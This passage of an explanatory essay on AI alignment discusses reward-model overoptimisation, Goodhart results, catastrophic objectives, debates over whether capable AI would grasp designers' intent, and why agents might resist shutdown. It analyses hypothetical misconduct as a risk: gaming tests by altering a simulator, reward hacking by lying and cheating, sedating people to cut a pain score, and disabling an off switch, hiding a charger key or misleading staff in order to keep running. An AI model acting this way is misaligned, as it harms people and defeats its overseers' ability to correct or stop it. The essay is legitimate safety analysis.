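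Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to that of an unselected plan. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. They also examined a common safeguard, which penalises a system for behaving too differently from an earlier, trusted version. A system that behaves normally 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise produces an output mistakenly scored at a million, has an average score of about 1,000. If the scores are heavy-tailed, the trusted version produces such outputs often enough that the penalty for this small change can be tiny.

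Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, networks that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to score a chatbot's answers. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests and were ambiguous in one. This is encouraging for those two models, but the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of true value, and the researchers think real errors probably aren't.

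A score with fixed limits, such as the robot's 0-to-10 pain score, cannot be wrong by an unlimited amount, but different plans can tie for the best score. Suppose one plan in 1,000 ends someone's pain, one in 100 only hides the person's face from the camera, and both kinds receive a perfect score of 0. Then ten out of every eleven plans with a perfect score hide the face. Searching through more plans finds more of both kinds in the same proportion.

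### What happens to learned scores in practice

In the standard experiment on this question, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure how far one can optimise a learned score before the results get worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to pick the better answer in each pair. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

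They optimised in two ways. In "best-of-n" sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the formula predicts answers worse than the ones the language model gave before anyone optimised it. Gao and colleagues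 settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers becoming unlike the proxy's training examples. For example, if longer answers were usually better in those examples, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers. Byrnes's frozen scorer has the same problem with video. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors more optimisation always helps.

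Some other findings are more reassuring. Larger proxies gave better results and held up better under optimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. But the researchers warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for systems that can. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, so the experiment does not measure any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

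Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 as the judge, and a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

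More labels help, but surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 99% of the variation in the main experiment, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. A plain logarithm did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

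Taken literally, the law means that doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion, and that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. A pain scorer frozen inside an agent was trained on a fixed number of labels, but the agent's search may improve with every faster computer and better world model. Designers who had matched the search to the labels at the start would have to restrain it more tightly as the agent improved.

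### Useless or catastrophic

In the heavy-tailed case, the true value falls back to the average. For a chatbot, that average is an ordinary answer from the original model, which is disappointing but seldom dangerous. The average may be much worse for a planner that can reshape its surroundings.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective will be very good at rearranging the world into something unrelated to what people need. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold set between the two robots' levels of performance. They refined the idea in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which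 defines catastrophe as undoing the benefits of past human activity.

One example is an AI that maintains software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. These changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely. A planner that reduces reported pain by interfering with the reports would likewise improve its score without reducing pain.

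Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designers' preferences the objective must contain for a highly capable agent to stay above the threshold. This is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list for one to be achievable. For the software agent, they suggest terabytes multiplied by millions or billions.

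The size of that figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, an agent with an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and any particular outcome is achievable one time in a billion. The theorem then requires at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. This is far less than the data used to train a modern language model, but a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so the designers would need more than two billion labels, thousands of times as many as Aouad and colleagues used. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger number because they assume safe outcomes are far rarer.

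They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real scorers do generalise. Aouad and colleagues trained theirs on one set of questions and used it to improve answers to a different set. A second theorem allows generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and the researchers leave fuller versions for later. The result is best read as showing how a capable agent with a fixed objective could lead to catastrophe, not how likely that is.

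The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Under a mild technical condition, however little information designers can supply, some objective combined with a limited amount of optimisation does better than leaving the agent uninformed. This fits the early rise in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but the law does not specify how much optimisation to allow.

### Hospitals paid on their pain scores

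In American hospitals, people turned a measure of pain into a target. In the mid-1990s, the American Pain Society proposed treating pain as the "fifth vital sign" and checking it along with pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure. Doctors had good reason to take pain more seriously, because they often undertreated it. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. According to *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship*, nurses had to assess pain as if it were an objective sign.

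The federal Medicare programme later based part of its payments to hospitals on a patient survey. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* lists the questions, which included how often a patient's pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help with it. None of them was about addiction. If opioids made patients happier with their pain treatment, a hospital could raise its score by prescribing drugs that harmed those patients after they went home.

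Many doctors believed this was happening. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (2020), several clinicians named the payment rule and the vital-sign campaign as influences on inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor said everybody tried to avoid a "not satisfied" on the pain question. Medicare meant the survey to assess hospitals, not individual doctors, but KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers* reported that hospitals often tied part of a doctor's pay to patient ratings.

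The evidence that opioids raised the scores is weak. KFF Health News mentions one study that found a possible link, but the difference was small and could have had other causes. A larger study, by Lee and colleagues (2017), covered more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals, according to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2017). AJMC's *HCAHPS Pain Scores Not Associated With Opioid Prescribing After Surgery* reports that pain scores averaged 69.5 at the hospitals that prescribed the least and 69.1 at those that prescribed the most. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) covers a hospital that cut its opioid prescriptions after hip surgery by 56.5%. Patients' ratings of their pain control did not change, though the study had only 113 patients, 25 of them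 treated after the cut.

These findings are compatible with the interviews, since a doctor who believes that opioids raise scores may prescribe more of them even if the belief is false. But interviews cannot show how many extra prescriptions the ratings caused, and there were other causes. *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* recounts that drug companies used the vital-sign slogan in their own marketing. The hospital case is therefore poor evidence that optimising a pain score caused the opioid crisis, but better evidence that a target can pressure people into doing something that doesn't improve the score. A planner with an accurate world model would instead drop the opioids and look for something that did raise the score.

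Officials eventually stopped tying hospital payments to the pain questions. In January 2016 they were still telling hospitals that the questions had a negligible effect on payment, according to a transcript from the Quality Reporting Center (2016). That July, they proposed to drop the answers from the payment formula but keep collecting and publishing them, as the American Hospital Association (2016) reported, and they confirmed the removal in November. They maintained that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, but wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel.

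*Cancer pain assessment and management* (2023) reports that many researchers failed to find better outcomes from numerical pain scores, and that the Joint Commission now considers such scores inadequate on their own. The commission asks hospitals to look at how pain affects what patients can do. Other researchers are trying to improve the score itself. In *Novel objective-subjective pain assessment score results in decreased opioid prescription after elective spine surgery* (2026), surgeons who used a partly objective score prescribed fewer opioids. The study was a small pilot, and nobody's pay depended on the new score.

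Medicare could correct its formula after doctors had worked under it for years, but designers who give an agent a pain cost that can't be changed would have to find the equivalent mistake before switching the agent on.

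## Would an intelligent agent not know what its designers meant?

The most common objection to the argument so far is that an agent clever enough to invent medicines and put everyone on drug drips would also understand that nobody who asked for less pain wanted universal sedation. Designers might therefore hope that it would notice a mistake in its objective and correct for it. Critics of AI risk have made versions of this objection for more than twenty years, and the one based on today's language models is considerably stronger than the early ones.

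### A machine that learns to recognise happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent lawyer could hunt for loopholes in them. Under his proposal, relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their source of reward.

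This is close to the frozen pain scorer that Byrnes later imagined for LeCun's agent. Hibbard also warned that maximising a single number, such as average happiness, might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his answer, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would also satisfy such a machine. In a draft book chapter three years later, he asked whether it would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the assumptions contradictory, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

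Yudkowsky (2006) answered by email that telling two pictures apart is different from sorting them as someone else would like. Any computer can tell a smiling person from a drawing of a smile because the pixels differ, but that difference does not determine whether both should count as happiness. Suppose the training examples are three smiling people, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats and boats, labelled negative. A rule that counts only smiling people fits all the examples, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley faces, because the examples include no such faces.

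Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, works out how many rules there are. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule gives a yes or no for each image, which makes

$$2^{\left(2^{65{,}536}\right)}$$

possible rules. A label settles the answer for one image only, so a million labels reduce the outer exponent by just a million. Learning works because every learning method favours some rules over others, for example simpler ones, but the rule it favours may not be the one the designers had in mind.

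Three days after the email, Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about such classifications, which is how they understand each other. He argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn the consensus and would then "know what we mean". He had already given up hard-wiring the recognition of people and their happiness. In a 2004 design that he had pointed out to Yudkowsky, the machine keeps learning to recognise them, guided by people's agreement.

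Hibbard's confidence in learning looks more reasonable now than it did then, since large networks have learned to use many everyday concepts much as people do. But his charge of contradiction does not fit his own 2001 design, in which a relatively simple machine classifies what counts as happiness and a complex one is rewarded according to those classifications. The complex machine could recognise that a drawing is not a person and still collect the reward for it. The 2004 design removes this problem if the recogniser improves as fast as the planner.

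Yudkowsky also argues that even if an AI classified every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would, it could still, once powerful enough, tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies. Rewarding the AI for people's agreement has the same weakness, because it could mass-produce whatever it counted as agreement.

### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, agreed with Hibbard. The nanny comes from an article by Gary Marcus, who imagined a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure that does so by putting us all on dopamine drips. Loosemore points out that we would question a person's sanity if they seriously proposed rewiring everyone's brain as the best route to happiness, yet in the scenario, a machine with the same idea is supposed to be superintelligent.

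That could mean only that the machine doesn't share our standards, so Loosemore offers a better argument that doesn't depend on human values. A superintelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short. When its programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from a design error, it has to reply "I don't care" for the scenario to work. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that knew it was fallible but had to act as if it were not would contain a contradiction. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, adds that a machine that ignored such an obvious mistake would probably have ignored others throughout its development, so it is hard to see how it could have become superintelligent.

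This is a good argument about beliefs, because a planner that doesn't correct its world model will make bad predictions, and its plans will fail. But an agent can ignore its designers' intentions and still predict accurately. If it predicts that the drips will keep people euphoric, and they do, its learning has no error to detect. The designers made the mistake when they chose the cost, and the agent learns by measuring its results against that same cost.

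A commenter on the longer essay imagined a machine programmed to maximise a quantity called B001, which its designers believe captures benevolence. The machine later realises that people actually mean something else, B002. The commenter asked why it would then change itself to maximise B002. Loosemore replied that this merely repeated the position the essay had refuted, and that the whole essay was about the gap between the code and ordinary benevolence. But his position still requires some part of the machine to treat that gap as a reason to act.

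Loosemore's candidate is checking code, which would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. According to him, Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore reasonably asks why a machine that is supposed to check before it acts would do that without checking first. A planner that treats approval as just another quantity to maximise can look for ways to manufacture it. But if every plan needs approval first, the plan to rewire the programmers needs it too. The protection then depends on how well the check is built, however intelligent the machine is.

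Loosemore also thinks the danger is specific to machines that reason with explicit logical statements and maximise a utility function. He prefers "swarm relaxation", in which a system reaches a decision by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as he believes human minds do. He predicts that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its contradiction and rebuild itself to work this way. LeCun's agent has something in common with both kinds of system. It consists of neural networks, which can be very sensitive to context, but it still looks for the plan that minimises a single total cost.

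### Where the designers' intention could enter

The agent that minimises pain minus pleasure scored the medicine at −280,000 and the drug drips at −4,897,100. If its designers tell it in plain English that they never wanted the drips, its perception module registers the message and its world model correctly predicts that the drips will horrify them. But its cost module still only adds up pain and pleasure. The designers' horror may add a few units of pain until they are on the drips too, but the agent still prefers the drips to the medicine.

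The critic doesn't help much, because it learns to predict the same cost. It may learn that annoyed designers interrupt the agent's work, which raises the cost later. The agent would then have a reason to avoid annoying them, but only as long as they could interrupt it.

Byrnes illustrates the difference between knowing and wanting in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). An observer sees Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream a few minutes later. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that the queue leads to it, but has a reason to join only if they already like ice cream. People easily overlook this condition because most of them also have some desire to fit in with others. A planner has no such desire unless its cost function or training supplies one.

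Designers could change the ranking directly by adding a term to the cost that penalises departures from their wishes. The term would have to penalise the drips by more than 4,617,100 points to rank them behind the medicine. Someone would also have to write a function that measures how far a predicted state departs from those wishes. The world model may contain an excellent answer, but a function that reads it out would have the same problem as the frozen pain scorer, because the model's internal numbers shift. If the function instead relies on what the designers say, it can give a perfect score to a state in which they are too drugged to object.

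Knowledge of what the designers meant could also shape the actor's proposals. If the actor proposed only plans that a decent doctor might think of, the cost module would never evaluate the drips. But LeCun's actor revises its proposals to lower their cost, so it could start with a decent plan and still end up proposing the drips.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is the general principle behind the reply to Loosemore. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains that intelligence here means skill in working out the means to an end. People who define intelligence to include wisdom can reject the thesis, but a planner that lacked wisdom would be just as good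 at carrying out its plans. For example, the household robot that drove past the trapped hand was no worse at predicting than the one that stopped to help.

Bostrom does not claim that all goals are equally likely, or that intelligent machines will probably have bad ones. He also allows exceptions, such as one quoted in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), where a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that people who can build human-level AI can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Even if this is true, a particular method of building AI might nearly always produce decent goals. The thesis therefore answers Loosemore, who thinks the nanny is incoherent, but not a critic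 who thinks developers' training methods make such a nanny unlikely.

### Giving instructions to a language model

Thorstad (2026) makes this second criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, as part of a wider case against fears of power-seeking AI. He starts with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living human tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

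Thorstad grants that designers could make such a mistake if they had to write the goal as a simple formula, but he argues that we can't assume a superintelligent system would need its goals in that form. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stressed in 2023 that language models show a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that the aim was to save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

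Thorstad's argument assumes less than Loosemore's, which required the machine to find a contradiction and repair itself. Thorstad assumes only that the same system interprets the instruction and chooses the action, and that it learned to do both from people. In that case, the ordinary meaning of "cure cancer" can influence the choice directly. He makes a similar point about learned goals that go wrong in new situations. A simple agent trained to open chests may end up collecting keys for their own sake, but a system that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge is less likely to make that mistake.

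The conversation is weak evidence. Thorstad suggested the terrible plan and asked for an opinion of it, whereas a planner would find the plan by searching and then carry it out. A model may also behave differently from how it talks. ChatGPT, for example, says people with psychosis should not be egged on and then eggs them on, according to *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns about superhuman AI. We need experiments and incident reports to learn how LLM agents behave, but Thorstad is right that nobody has to give them a goal as a line of code.

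### Agents that imitate and agents that plan

Byrnes largely accepts this about language models, but he thinks we can infer little from it about the agents that worry him, because their abilities have a different source. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI that does something impressive cannot have chosen its actions at random, and that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI does what it has learned a skilled person would do. The other is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI searches for actions that will bring about the future it wants.

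A language model learns to imitate people during pretraining, the long first stage in which it predicts human text. Seeing that the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same context, and it doesn't need to want to imitate anyone. Byrnes thinks the model picks up human-like desires and habits along with the behaviour, because they underlie the text. A planner or reinforcement learning agent might see the same text, but would learn from it only how people behave. Its goals come from a reward function that programmers write in code.

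He estimated in 2025 that imitation was about 99% of the explanation for a language model's skilled behaviour. He illustrated this with made-up probabilities that a model would produce a difficult mathematical proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, the probability doubles about 156 times in pretraining and about 8 times afterwards, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the doublings. But the last eight doublings turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds, and the training that produces them could also change how it succeeds.

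### Language models that also learn from rewards

Byrnes worries about those later stages. Training on human feedback selects for nice behaviour, but it can't distinguish behaviour that will stay nice from behaviour that will turn treacherous given an opportunity. He is not very concerned about this in models that have had little other reinforcement learning, because nice behaviour in human text is seldom part of a plot. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, however, selects for success by any available means. In *Foom & Doom 2* he mentions early training tasks in which models succeeded by lying and cheating. He expects developers to fix such bugs but doubts that they can remove the pressure entirely, and says people should worry more about language models if this kind of training increases.

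Reinforcement learning's share of training has grown, and readers of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* used this to challenge its division between imitation and the pursuit of a goal. One commented that the growth should reduce confidence that abilities come mostly from pretraining. The same reader suggested that a model that starts from imitation could become a capable planner and keep human-like goals. Another doubted that there were only two categories, since people also learn from surprising observations, which seems to be neither.

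Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and have to invent whole new sciences, as humans did. Some process must select which new ideas to keep, and he argues that this selection will go wrong unless it tests them against some objective. As the models learn from the ideas they keep, the influence of the original human text fades. He thought that the language models of early 2026 could not invent sciences this way at all. If later models can, he expects them to become ruthless in the process.

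The second reader agreed that the models would probably have to keep updating themselves, but thought developers could keep training their character too. Suppose pretraining counts as 100 units and each later year adds 10. After 90 years, pretraining makes up 10% of the total. But if 2 of every 10 new units are character training, character training's share rises towards 20%. A fifth of the training need not produce a fifth of the motivation, so this isn't conclusive, but it shows that the influence of good examples need not fade to nothing. This reader thought such AIs would more likely than not turn out nice, but was less confident about superintelligent ones. The first reader expected developers to make ruthless planners by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

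Byrnes himself allows in *Foom & Doom 2* that a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about what results, so a capable planner need not be completely ruthless. The disagreement is mostly about whether training for success weakens the restraint a model learned from human text, and how much of it other training can restore.

### Which designs the objection defeats

The objection works best against stories in which a system based on a language model takes an English instruction absurdly literally. Thorstad gives a good reason to expect that such a system, if asked to reduce pain, would turn to medicines instead of universal sedation. The system may not need a complete grasp of human values either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the most important motivations for following instructions safely are those that make an AI reject opportunities to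 go rogue, which leaves more room for error in its other motivations. But the more reinforcement learning a system receives, the less its origins in human text can guarantee that it will reject such opportunities.

The objection does not apply to an agent that plans from a cost written in code, such as LeCun's, even if its world model gives it a better understanding of people than they have of themselves. Its designers could try adding a language model that scores each predicted future for how much pain it contains, or how far it departs from their wishes. The cost would then reflect the ordinary meaning of words like "pain", but the planner could also find futures that exploit the scorer's errors, as it could with any learned measure of pain. Byrnes expects a similar proposal, which uses a trained classifier as the reward function, to fail in this way, with worse consequences than when an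 over-optimised chatbot just prints "bean bean bean".

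## Why would an agent with a harmless-sounding cost resist being switched off?

An agent that minimizes a cost such as human pain or undelivered coffee may resist being switched off, even if the cost has no term for survival and the agent doesn't fear death, want power or dislike anyone. It can't relieve pain or fetch coffee while it is off, so if it plans far enough ahead, it may calculate that its total cost is lower when nobody can reach its off switch.

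### A chess robot and a cup of coffee

In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot to explain why an agent would resist being switched off. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), points out that the robot plays no more games once it is turned off, so by its own standard it should try hard to prevent that. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more time, space, energy and matter. It would protect the goal itself, too. If an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to burn books, the changed agent will work against everything the original wanted, so the original has a reason to prevent the change.

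In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, although some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. He calls these behaviours drives, which he defines in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on his website Self-Aware Systems, as "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". Designers can therefore try to contradict them, and much of the later dispute is about how hard that is.

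Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading because an agent can pursue these means without any urge to, as people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble. He also thinks that keeping its goals may matter more to a software agent than keeping its body. If a copy with the same cost is running elsewhere, the agent loses little when someone wipes one computer, but it loses a great deal if someone rewrites the cost in every copy.

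Stuart Russell argues that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He describes a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time by leaving the person alone and every time by pressing the button. Pressing the button is the best policy however small the risk, because the model includes no penalty for it. If pressing it had a 2% chance of breaking the robot, leaving the person alone would be better. The model shows that a robot can act as if it had a survival instinct without anyone programming one, but not how often real robots will be in such a position.

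### Hunger, the agent's own pain, and curiosity

The argument is more realistic when applied to LeCun's list of possible drives than to chess or coffee. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes applies it to three of them. A robot with a hunger cost, which rises as its battery empties, may predict that people will sometimes fail to recharge it. It then has a reason to sweet-talk them into recharging it or, better still, to make sure it can recharge without asking. If the owner of the household robot locked the charger in a cupboard every night, the robot could lower its expected hunger by hiding the key.

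The robot's own pain works the same way, because people might cause it or fail to prevent it. An engineer who wants to stress-test the robot's arm could hurt it, and the robot could avoid this if it were able to refuse. The owners of a curious robot may want it to fold the same laundry every day. More control over its life would let the robot look for something more interesting.

Designers could remove all three drives, but Byrnes replies that an agent may need curiosity to learn, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. Treating the robot well would probably help, because a robot that can rely on being recharged gains little from controlling the charger. People also feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues, but Byrnes points out that most of them also value kindness and friendship for their own sake. Someone without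 those motives may cooperate only while it benefits them. The same would be true of LeCun's agent unless its cost gave it similar motives.

### What the off switch is worth to an agent that reduces pain

Human pain seems a less selfish thing to put in a cost than hunger, but it can give an agent a larger reason to stay on. Return to the 1,000 people who each suffer 10 units of pain a year. From year 6 to year 50, the agent's medicine prevents 4,000 units a year, or 180,000 in total. Suppose that only the agent can make the medicine and that each year, before that year's benefit, there is a 10% chance that its designers will shut it down for good. The probability that it is still running is 0.9 in the first of those years, 0.9² in the second, and so on. It therefore expects to prevent

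$$4{,}000 \times \left(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^{45}\right) \approx 35{,}700$$

units of pain. If it could remove the risk completely, it would prevent 180,000, so disabling the switch is worth about 144,300 units.

| Chance of shutdown each year | Pain the agent expects to prevent | Value of disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35,700 | 144,300 |
| 1% | 144,100 | 35,900 |
| 0.1% | 175,900 | 4,100 |

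These values are in units of human pain, so they measure how much pain the agent would cause to protect itself. If it faced a 10% risk of being switched off, it could make a guard's life ten times as painful for all 45 years, adding 4,050 units, and still gain far more than it lost. Even at a risk of one in a thousand, it would roughly break even.

The agent in this example places no value on itself. If people could make the medicine without it, shutdown would not increase pain, and the agent would have no reason to resist. If the designers wanted to replace it with a machine that prevents 5,000 units of pain a year, its objective would favor making the switch as soon as possible. But designers are most likely to switch an agent off when they dislike what it does. If the agent is sedating everyone and they shut it down to install a planner that behaves more acceptably, total pain rises. The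 agent's cost function counts that rise as a loss, so the agent has a reason to resist.

### Agents that would rather be off

All of this assumes that pain still counts after the agent has stopped running. If the programmer instead ends the sum at shutdown, as training programs commonly do when a run is over, the result reverses. Both columns below show the total cost of years 6 to 50.

| Plan | Pain counts after shutdown | Sum stops at shutdown |
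|---|---|---|
| Keep running and make the medicine | 270,000 | 270,000 |
| Shut down at the start of year 6 | 450,000 | 0 |

With the sum in the right-hand column, the agent tries to get itself switched off. An agent that minimises only its own discomfort may do the same. If the household robot's hunger averages 3 on a scale where 0 is best, it will total 3,000 over 1,000 more steps, while being off adds nothing.

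*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this. It studies AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run, and a simpler agent that already knows how its environment works. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and shows that both agents value death the same as receiving zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and the simpler agent has at least one option worth more than zero, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

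Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best, but it can when one option is to be switched off and receive zero. An agent that expects 0.6 per step for 100 steps would get 60 by staying on, so it avoids being switched off. If 1 is subtracted from each reward, staying on gives −40, and being switched off is better. LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as discomfort, with pain scoring high and pleasure scoring "low or negative". Whether his agent would protect its off switch or press it could therefore depend on where the designers happened to set zero, and on what the code returns for a robot that is off.

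Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could exploit a preference for being off. An agent with that preference might shut itself down once it was able to, before it became capable enough to be a threat. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk. If it couldn't reach its own switch, it might behave badly until somebody switched it off. An agent that could reach the switch might first make sure that no one could ever turn it on again.

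### What the argument depends on

Even when shutdown would raise its cost, an agent resists only if it plans far enough ahead, knows people might switch it off, has a workable way to stop them, and has nothing in its cost that outweighs the gain from resisting.

Over a single year, removing a 10% risk reduces the agent's expected cost by 400 units. If disabling the switch would cause 1,000 units of pain, an agent that planned one year ahead would leave it alone, but one that planned 45 years ahead would disable it. A short planning horizon doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the switch alone in LeCun's design, because the critic is supposed to estimate what happens after the last planned step. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), which responds to a different proposal, grants that a goal limited to the next hour might reduce the incentive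 to seize control. But the limit would also remove the agent's ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of the reason for building it.

To resist shutdown, an agent also needs some representation of the people who might interrupt it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) dismisses Omohundro's argument, which is fair for ordinary chess programs because they search only through moves on a board, and no legal move disables a power switch. That reasoning doesn't cover a household robot whose world model includes its owner, although the robot may be slow to learn about shutdown, since permanent shutdown leaves it no memory to learn from. Martin and colleagues found that AIXI becomes more confident that its surroundings are safe as it survives more risks. A real agent could still learn about off switches by seeing people use them on other machines.

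Resistance can also fail. Suppose the designers permanently shut down any agent they catch tampering with its switch. At a 10% annual risk of being switched off, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 20%, because the agent gives up a guaranteed 35,700 units for a chance at 180,000. At a 1% risk, the chance of success has to be above 80%, because an agent that people seldom interrupt has more to lose from a fight. Bostrom similarly notes that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to get them easily or has rivals of similar power. However, persuading the staff that nothing is wrong is less risky than fighting them and may work just as well.

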